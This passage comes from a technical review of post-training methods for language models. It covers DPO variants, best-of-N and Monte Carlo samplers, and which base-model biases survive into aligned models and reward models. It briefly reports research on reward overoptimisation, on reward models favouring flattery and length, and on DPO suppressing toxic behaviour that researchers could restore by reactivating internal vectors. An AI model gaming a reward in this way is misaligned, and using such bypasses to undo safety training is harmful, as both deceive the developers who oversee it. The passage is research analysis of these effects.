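Their repair changes one term of the loss. Where the base model prefers the rejected response, the new loss treats the two responses as equally likely under the base model. In the worked example, this raises the weight from 0.45 to 0.52, so training keeps moving the model towards the chosen response. The method improved on DPO by an average of 41.2 per cent in relative terms on two instruction-following tests. But it ignores the prior on the pairs where the prior disagrees with the raters, so its optimum is generally not the posterior. The better scores are evidence for aiming at a different target, and don't show that the method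 gets closer to the posterior.

Other variants drop the base model from the loss altogether. SimPO, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, compares average log-probabilities per token and asks for a minimum margin γ:

L = −log σ(β · log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens. ORPO adds a comparison of odds to ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. These losses train on the model's own probabilities, which determine what users see. According to Yuan and colleagues, earlier work found that after DPO, the order of two responses by implicit reward matched their order by probability only about half the time.

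Without the adjustments for length and margin, a loss like SimPO's has an optimum proportional to exp(r/β). This is the posterior for a base model that gives every string, including gibberish, the same probability. In practice the model stays fluent because training still starts from the base model, as in RL without a KL penalty, and ends well before that optimum.

### When the base model has nearly lost the good response

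A prior can also fail by giving good responses too little probability. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones, including some that the developer may want. Developers commonly distill a model first and then align the smaller one. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) recommend aligning the large model before distilling it.

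In their simulation, the true distribution had eight clusters of points, the large model had six, and the distilled model had three or four. They aligned both models towards one chosen cluster with PPO, GRPO and DPO, using 20 random seeds. Distilling before aligning consistently gave worse results. With SmolLM2, a family of small language models, it also led to lower rewards, and the models produced the target behaviour less reliably.

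Cha and Cho argue that in RL, the KL penalty on a good response approaches infinity as its base probability approaches zero. This is right, but the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. If distillation cuts a response's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million, an extra reward of β·log 10,000, or 0.92 at β = 0.1, restores its old odds against other responses.

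For DPO, they argue that the training signal vanishes on such pairs. But every pair starts with a weight of one half, whatever the base model's preference. If the base odds are a million to one against the preferred response and β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.20 by the time training has made the two responses equally likely, so learning has slowed but not stopped. Their other explanation, that a response the model hardly ever gives will seldom enter the comparisons, seems stronger at this β. Aligning first also means aligning a larger model, so some of the advantage may come from its greater capacity.

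### Does DPO remove toxic behaviour or bypass it?

Even when DPO changes a model's outputs as intended, the old behaviour may remain available inside the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues gave an early account of this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They built 24,576 pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences and used them to train GPT-2-medium, a raw pretrained model. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

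DPO hardly changed the weights. Each part of the network, including the vectors that make toxic words more likely, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. These vectors became less active because many small changes elsewhere kept the network's internal state away from the regions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and they restored the behaviour by reactivating the vectors.

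*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that this explanation was incomplete. In four pretrained models, the researchers set only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2-medium, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. Slightly more than half of these neurons reduced the toxic signal and the others increased it.

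Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that reduced the signal into four groups, according to whether they pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting the activations of all four groups to their post-DPO values lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. This can beat DPO because the groups leave out the neurons whose shifts increased the signal.

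According to the correction, the bypass is spread over the whole network, but this doesn't show that DPO erased anything. Yang and colleagues also found that the weights barely changed, and suggest KL regularisation as the reason, though short training with small steps could have the same effect. *MetaSteer* simplifies further by treating DPO's effect as a shift of the hidden state in one direction, an approximation that holds only for small changes.

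Bypassing toxic behaviour is compatible with reaching the posterior, because the posterior also gives toxic responses some probability. The formula describes only output probabilities, so two networks with the same ones could differ in how easily an attacker can restore the behaviour by changing their internals.

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO's shifts by editing activations, without training the model or changing its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, one setting reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.183, while DPO reduced it to 0.241. That setting also damaged ordinary text more than DPO did. It lowered a score for overlap with real Wikipedia sentences from 0.225 to 0.193, while DPO lowered it to 0.221.

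## What changes when the conditioning is done at inference time?

RL and DPO train a network's weights to approximate the posterior. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged, generate many responses to each prompt, and choose among them so that the user receives an exact or approximate sample from the posterior.

### Rejection sampling

Suppose no reward exceeds some limit R. We can draw a response y from the base model, accept it with probability exp((r(x,y) − R)/β), and draw again if we reject it. The probability of drawing and accepting y is π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) times a constant, so the accepted responses follow the posterior exactly.

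The average number of draws is exp(R/β)/Z(x). In the earlier example with the stereotyped answer, the average is only 1.2 at β = 0.5, because most of the base model's answers have the top reward. In the mushroom example, where the best answer has a prior probability of 1 per cent, it is 64 at β = 0.25.

Rejection sampling is much harder with real responses. Nobody knows the highest reward in advance, and a limit that is too high by δ multiplies the number of draws by exp(δ/β). If the limit is too low, responses that score above it appear less often than they should. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, note that when rewards run from 0 to R, the number of draws can grow as fast as exp(R/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, that means about 22,000 draws at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, call rejection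 sampling the obvious solution but reject it because it requires too much computation. They instead train a second model to imitate the posterior.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has a fixed cost of N draws, but it samples from a different distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns y with probability

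F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

because all N draws must score no higher than y, and at least one must be y itself. When y is improbable, this is close to π0(y|x)·N·F(y)^(N−1). The weight exp(r/β)/Z(x) has given way to N·F(y)^(N−1), which depends only on the response's rank. Doubling every reward would therefore change nothing, and no response can become more than N times as likely as it was.

The same weight gives the KL divergence. If every response is improbable, the rank of a random draw is close to a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The winner's rank u is the largest of N such numbers, and the average of log u is −1/N. Averaging log(N·u^(N−1)) gives

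log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers long treated this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that best-of-N beats a single draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent for N = 16.

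The mushroom example shows how best-of-N differs from a posterior at the same KL divergence.

| | A, confident guess | B, cautious | C, cautious and informative | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.003 | 0.848 | 0.149 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Posterior, β = 0.37 | 0.097 | 0.597 | 0.307 | 1.21 | 1.29 |

Best-of-16 nearly eliminates the confident guess, since it returns one only if all 16 draws are confident guesses. But it can raise the best answer's probability at most 16-fold, while the posterior raises it 31-fold.

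As N grows, best-of-N moves towards the top-scoring response rather than towards a fixed posterior. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the typical reward under best-of-N roughly matches that of a posterior with β ≈ σ/√(2·log N). A correction brings this β to 0.32σ at N = 1,000. Only the typical reward matches, because the spread of rewards shrinks under best-of-N as N grows but stays at σ under the posterior.

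A trait unrelated to reward keeps its base rate at every N. Suppose 30 per cent of the base model's responses mention a brand name, and the share is the same at every level of reward. Best-of-N chooses by reward alone, so the response it chooses still has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the brand. The stereotype in the earlier example, however, appeared only in correct answers, so its share rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent as best-of-N selects correct answers.

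Best-of-N uses only the rank of each response, so it also treats a disastrous response like any other at the bottom of the ranking. In the same example, best-of-2 gives the harmful answer only when both samples are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 draws. The posterior at β = 0.5 gives slightly fewer rude answers than best-of-2, and it gives the harmful answer only once in 250,000 draws.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

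Rejection sampling and best-of-N score only finished responses, so they waste computation on responses that were going badly from the first sentence. Sequential Monte Carlo drops poor responses early. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use it with learned look-ahead functions to sample from the posterior.

The ideal look-ahead function is V(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the completions of a partial response s, which appeared earlier in the formula for the posterior's next token. Nobody can compute it exactly, so Zhao and colleagues train a network ψ(s) to approximate it. The procedure then works on K partial responses at once:

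1. Extend each partial response by one token from the base model.
2. Give each a weight equal to ψ after the new token divided by ψ before it.
3. Draw K partial responses from the current set in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. At the last token, use the true exp(r/β) in place of ψ, and pick one response in proportion to the final weights.

The look-ahead values cancel between successive steps of a response, leaving only exp(r/β). The returned response therefore approaches a draw from the posterior as K grows, even with a poor ψ, though a poor ψ makes the method inefficient. The method requires generating K responses per prompt and training ψ for each new reward. Tokens can also be sampled from the base model steered by ψ, with the weights changed to match, and this usually requires a much smaller K.

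Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, by trying to sample stories that a classifier rated as more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Sequential Monte Carlo with tokens drawn from the base model came close to exact sampling when given enough samples, and using ψ to steer the choice of tokens reduced the number needed by orders of magnitude.

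### Markov chain Monte Carlo

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, revises one complete response again and again. It starts with a draw from the base model, picks a position in it at random, keeps the text before that position, and has the base model write the rest afresh. It then replaces the old response with the new one with probability

min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · (old length/new length)}.

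The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model wrote the new ending. The ratio of lengths corrects for the random choice of position. At β = 0.5, a new response of equal length always replaces the old one if it scores higher, and does so 37 per cent of the time if it scores half a point lower. Accepting some lower-scoring responses makes the procedure a sampler rather than a search for the highest reward.

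The sequence converges to the posterior from any starting response as the number of steps grows. Each step rewrites half a response on average, so a thousand steps generate about half as many tokens as a thousand separate responses. But the steps have to run one after another, so the user waits longer. QAlign doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities, so in principle it works with a closed model that can continue a given text.

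The opening of a response changes slowly, because only one proposal in 200 redraws the first token of a 200-token response. If the first few words determine whether the response is a refusal, the chain may need a great many steps before its mix of refusals and answers matches the posterior's.

### A clean test of what the prior passes on

Inference-time methods give the cleanest test of inheritance because they leave the base model unchanged. A flaw in the output can come only from the base model, the reward, or a sampler that stopped too soon. A developer can check the base model by counting how often the flaw appears in unselected draws, the reward by comparing the scores of responses with and without the flaw, and the sampler by running it for longer. After a training run, a flaw has many more possible causes, including sampling noise, a stalled optimiser, and changes that spill over from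 other prompts.

The test works only if the sampler targets the right distribution. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which favours the most likely tokens, changes the prior, and so does cutting off unlikely tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing the highest-valued token at each step doesn't sample from the posterior, even with perfect look-ahead functions.

Voting also distorts the result. QAlign produces hundreds of samples, and Faria and Smith return the most common final answer among them. This is sensible for arithmetic, but if 60 per cent of the posterior's samples repeat a popular myth and 40 per cent correct it, a vote among a thousand samples will return the myth almost every time. Measuring what the posterior inherits from the base model therefore requires counting how often a trait appears in individual samples.

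### Coverage, and the harm from too many draws

Selection can only find good responses that the base model produces. Huang, Block and colleagues make this precise with a coverage coefficient. For any high-reward distribution q that one would like to match, let

C = Σ q(y|x)² / π0(y|x).

If q is the base model restricted to good answers, and those answers have a total prior probability of 2 per cent, then C is 1/0.02 = 50. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that every selection method has some case where its true reward is at least √(C·ε²)/4 lower than q's, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. With C = 50 and ε = 0.1, this minimum shortfall is about 0.18, and more computation can't remove it.

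For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms, up to constants and logarithms: C/N times the highest possible reward, and √(N·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. The first term falls as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because best-of-N can make a response N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by N.

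A small example shows the rise and fall. Suppose good answers make up 10 per cent of the base model's responses and score 0.9. A worthless kind of response makes up 0.1 per cent, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 1. The rest are worthless and score 0.

| N | Chance that best-of-N returns a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

At β = 0.1, the posterior gives a good answer 97 per cent of the time, and a sampler that converges to it gets closer to that figure with more computation. This protection against the overrated response depends on keeping β fixed, because at β = 0.02 the posterior itself returns that response 60 per cent of the time.

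Huang, Block and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism instead of the KL posterior, citing an earlier proof that in some cases the posterior misses the best possible guarantee at every β. Their method replaces the posterior's exponential weight with a linear one, max(0, (r − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ get zero probability, and those with equal rewards keep their prior odds. The largest weight is about the maximum reward divided by β, rather than an exponential of that ratio, which makes rejection sampling practical. They prove that the method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and that drawing more responses can't push it below that guarantee.

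The experiments used four reward models and up to 8,192 draws. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model for Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Best-of-N did worse than no selection with the weakest reward model, but matched the new method with the two largest. Many of the differences across the tasks were not statistically significant. The setup also favoured the new method, which used its best β, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 draws and would have lost less performance if N had been tuned.

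### The routes side by side

The best-known comparison of best-of-N with RL is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. It then optimised fine-tuned GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models with PPO and with best-of-N. Under both methods, the score from the large model, called the "gold" score, rose and then fell. The gold score followed d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d·(a − b·log d) for RL, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and the constants a and b differ between the methods.

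RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues calculated best-of-N's divergence with a formula that later proved to be an upper bound, so they may have understated the gap. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods had similar gold scores, though RL reached a slightly higher peak. They suggest that RL training can make changes that add divergence without affecting the reward. Such changes could raise or lower the rates of traits unrelated to reward, which best-of-N leaves at their base rates. Gao and colleagues didn't look at such traits. They also set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their RL runs, so the runs don't test how well RL reaches a posterior.

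In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the posterior itself instead of RL. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then either applied best-of-N or weighted the whole pool by exp(r/β). They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The exact law remains uncertain, since log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

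Their theory explains why the two methods should behave alike. If true rewards are normally distributed, the square-root limit given earlier, σ·√(2·KL), stops rising once the KL divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, no method can improve quality by moving further from the base model. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a model, so the experiment doesn't show how one would compare. At very small β, their weighted pool also turns into best-of-8,192, since the top response gets all the weight.

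Only Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from the posterior directly. They used two small base models with β = 1, and the reward was the log of a classifier's probability that a story was toxic or that a review had one star. The table compares PPO with DPG, which trains the weights to minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, and with single draws from the base model steered by ψ. Figures are in nats, and π is each method's output distribution.

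| Method | Toxic stories, KL(π‖π*) | Toxic stories, KL(π*‖π) | One-star reviews, KL(π‖π*) | One-star reviews, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by ψ | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO came closest to the posterior in the direction it optimises, KL(π‖π*), and was furthest from it in the other, KL(π*‖π). KL(π*‖π) is large when a model gives too little probability to responses that the posterior contains, so we would expect this pattern if PPO leaves out some kinds of toxic story. The steered model had no resampling here, and full sequential Monte Carlo should come closer. Steering did worse on a third task, filling in the middle of a story, where DPG was much closer to the posterior in both directions.

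Faria and Smith included DPO in their comparison. They ran QAlign and best-of-N on Tülu3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, with a reward model trained on the preference data that Tülu 3's developers had used for the DPO version. Each method used 1,024 samples per question. Weighted voting counts each of the base model's answers in proportion to exp(r/β).

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
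|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, weighted voting | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign's lead over DPO comes from advanced mathematics and TruthfulQA. On the other three tests, DPO was ahead by less than a point. Best-of-N did badly partly because it returns a single response, while the other methods take a vote across several.

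QAlign and weighted voting converge to the same decision with unlimited samples, but after 1,024 samples their scores were still eight points apart. At least one of them was therefore far from its limit, so QAlign's scores are not reliable estimates of the exact posterior's scores. Faria and Smith also chose β = 0.5 so that the chain would accept about half its proposals, independently of the DPO model's β.

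### Which flaws have researchers compared?

TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring an inherited flaw under both training-time and inference-time conditioning, because its questions invite falsehoods that people commonly repeat. Voting among the fine-tuned model's answers scored 43.7, DPO with voting scored 45.4, and QAlign scored 51.5. These scores suggest that DPO left nearly all of the problem in place and QAlign removed somewhat more of it, but because of the voting, they don't show how often a single response would be false.

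*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-family methods also overoptimise, and that the curve used for RL fits their win rates well. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't stop the overoptimisation. The earlier results on sycophancy covered best-of-N and PPO.

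None of these side-by-side studies measured stereotypes, political slant, variety or rare harmful behaviour. Common traits would be easy to measure. Weighting a pool of base-model responses by exp(r/β) predicts how often a trait should appear in the posterior, and this could be compared with how often it appears in models trained with RL and DPO from the same base model and reward. Rare behaviour is much harder to study this way. Aouad and colleagues collected just over a million responses, so a behaviour that the base model produces once in a million draws would appear about once in their collection.

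## Which biases of the base model survive post-training?

Several studies have tracked social and political leanings across training stages. π0 is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, so a bias learned from web text must survive fine-tuning before reweighting can keep, strengthen or remove it.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether a fine-tuned model's biases come from its pretraining or its fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained networks, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's developers had used Flan, which recasts more than 1,000 language tasks as instructions. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each network on both collections, which they call cross-tuning. They repeated each run with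 three random seeds, producing twelve models.

They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If the added number raises the answer, the model shows the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic effect and a negative score means an effect opposite to the human bias.

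If the instruction data determined the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar bias scores, whereas if pretraining did, models built on the same pretrained network should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, and is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The last column below comes from a check on six models that other developers made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT as instruction data.

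| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, separate scenarios | Llama2 and Mistral, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained network | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by pretrained network fits best in every column, or ties with an algorithm that was free to choose its own groups, but the separation is weak. With one score per bias, models from different networks were on average 12 per cent further apart than models from the same network, while models trained on different instruction data were 4 per cent further apart than models trained on the same data. When the researchers kept the scenarios separate, the effect of instruction data was also statistically significant. The check on Llama2 and Mistral also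 favours grouping by pretrained network, but it can't establish much. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping could not pass the usual 5 per cent significance test.

The effects of the base model and the data varied from bias to bias. The framing effect, a change of choice when the same facts are worded differently, averaged 0.52 and 0.47 in the OLMo models and 0.11 and 0.13 in the T5 models, with little difference between the two datasets. The endowment effect, the overvaluing of things one already owns, averaged −0.55 in OLMo with Tulu-2 and −0.15 with Flan. The random seed could matter as much as the base model or the data. Three T5 models trained on the same data with different seeds scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group.

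The design may also favour pretraining as the explanation. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Lighter training changes the pretrained network less. The large gap in framing bias between the retrained T5 and OLMo models is missing from the originals. The T5 version that its developers fully trained on Flan scored 0.44, more than the 0.35 of OLMo's own fine-tuned version. Across all the biases, the retrained models' averaged scores correlated with those of the originals at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The Llama2 and Mistral models help address this concern, because their developers had trained all the weights.

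### Biases that appear only after tuning

Some of the biases that depended on the pretrained network could not be measured in that network itself. The clearest case is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table gives belief bias scores for valid arguments and scores for the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over uncertain ones of higher value.

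| Bias | Network | Pretrained | Developers' tuned version | Retrained on Tulu-2 | Retrained on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Belief bias | T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Certainty effect | OLMo | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Certainty effect | T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero for belief bias. After fine-tuning, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, and swapping their fine-tuning data did not change the signs. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that fine-tuning then brings out.

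A simpler possibility is that the pretrained networks were answering mostly at random. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 28.6 per cent and T5 scored 23.0 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, where chance is 25 per cent. A network that can't answer multiple-choice questions will show no bias on them, even if it has learned one from its training text.

If the bias was absent from the pretrained network's probabilities, the posterior formula does not describe how it was inherited. In this experiment, models built on the same network seem to have responded to training in similar ways, whereas the same examples seem to have pushed two different networks in different directions. Models inherit such a tendency through the weights, which the formula does not include.

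The experiment therefore tests the posterior account only indirectly. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward or KL penalty, so the results are evidence about how π0 got its biases, not about how reweighting changes them. But biases inherited through the weights can also affect the reward, because developers build reward models from language models.

### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much a reward model's scores still reflect the language model it was built on. They studied ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

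Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half were about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families still put communion ahead of agency. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

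In earlier work by the same group, one reward model gave its top score to "Love" and another from the same developer gave its top score to "Freedom". Both were trained on the same comparisons, made by the same raters, so the raters can't explain the difference.

Christian and colleagues traced this leaning to the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same split in the instruction-tuned and purely pretrained versions. Unlike belief bias, this leaning was measurable before any fine-tuning.

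They also solved the posterior formula for the reward, as DPO does, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward depends on the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each word. Words that neither model would produce dominate the raw log-ratios, so the researchers weighted each log-ratio by the average of the word's two probabilities. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. They repeated this for every pairing of three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

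Finally, the researchers trained new reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and closing it took about 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

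Differences between base models were more persistent in two cases. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama-based models at the largest quantity of data. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, also still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. This term may also preserve the network's biases, but no one has tested this separately.

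These results concern scores for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues argue that the leanings carry over to language models trained with such rewards. This is plausible, but they did not train any such models. The training runs they did do used small networks and tracked only two dimensions of value.

### When the same leaning enters twice

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence, assuming that the evidence adds new information. If the reward model has inherited biases from the base model, part of the evidence repeats the prior, and those biases are counted twice.

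Suppose raters are indifferent between an answer that praises freedom and one that praises love, and the base model gives the first 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. A reward model that had learned the raters' views perfectly would score the answers equally, and the posterior odds would stay at 3 to 1. Now suppose the reward model comes from the same base model, and its scores retain a tenth of the base model's log-odds. It then scores the freedom answer higher by 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds by exp(0.11/0.1), or about 3, so the aligned model gives the freedom answer at odds of about 9 to 1.

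| Reward model | Share for freedom, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Same leaning as the base model | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Opposite leaning, equally strong | 73% | 50% | 25% |

In general, if the reward model's score is the raters' reward r plus κ·log π0, the posterior is proportional to

π0(y|x)^(1 + κ/β) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The prior is now raised to the power 1 + κ/β instead of 1. Lowering β therefore strengthens the prior's bias on any question where the raters have no preference, because the prior's direct influence stays the same while its influence through the reward grows. Ordinarily, lowering β helps the reward outweigh a biased prior.

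Ordinary tests of a reward model would hardly detect this. Under the usual preference model, a score difference of 0.11 predicts that raters will choose the freedom answer 53 per cent of the time, when they actually choose it 50 per cent of the time. An error of three percentage points on a few kinds of question has almost no effect on a benchmark score, yet it moved the aligned model from 75 to 90 per cent.

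A clear preference among the raters would still prevail. If 60 per cent of them chose the love answer, an accurate reward model would reduce the freedom answer to 5 per cent at β = 0.1, and the leaning model would reduce it to 13 per cent. Double counting distorts the result most where raters are nearly indifferent or the comparisons didn't cover the question.

The value of κ in this example is invented. Christian and colleagues report mainly how the reward models ranked words, and ranks can't be converted into κ. Other work suggests that the relation between models affects scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that an automatic judge gives a student model inflated scores when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models favoured the styles of particular language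 models and also had the familiar biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. Adjusting the reward models' internal representations with a small amount of labelled data reduced some of these biases, but others were hard to correct this way.

Taking the reward model from another family replaces one bias with another, and the two may be the same. Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, but their reward models both lean towards communion. Choosing the reward model with the best benchmark score does not reliably avoid bias either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models for social bias and examined five closely. Of those five, the model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another, and the direction of the bias differed between models. A gender bias in the reward model might therefore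 reinforce or offset the base model's, depending on the pair.

DPO avoids this route because it has no separate reward model. Some dependence remains, since developers often use language models to write the responses in preference datasets and to judge between them.

### Political leanings before and after tuning

Researchers have measured political opinions at more stages of training than any other leaning, and their results conflict. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 3 after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The study gave each version 239 statements on eight policy issues, taken from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly. On every issue, the model's stance kept the same direction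 at each stage and changed only in strength. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and opposed restrictive migration policy at all three stages.

The leaning may have been inherited from pretraining, learned again in fine-tuning, or both, because the data leaned left at every stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in samples of OLMo 3's pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the supervised data, and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data. The stances in the data correlated with those of the model at 0.91 to 0.96 across the eight issues at every stage, but because all the datasets leaned the same way, these correlations can't show which of them was responsible. The DPO ratio is especially hard to interpret, because a leaning shared by the preferred and rejected responses has no direct effect on DPO.

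*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' opinions on US Supreme Court cases with their training text and found no significant correlation between those opinions and the post-training data.

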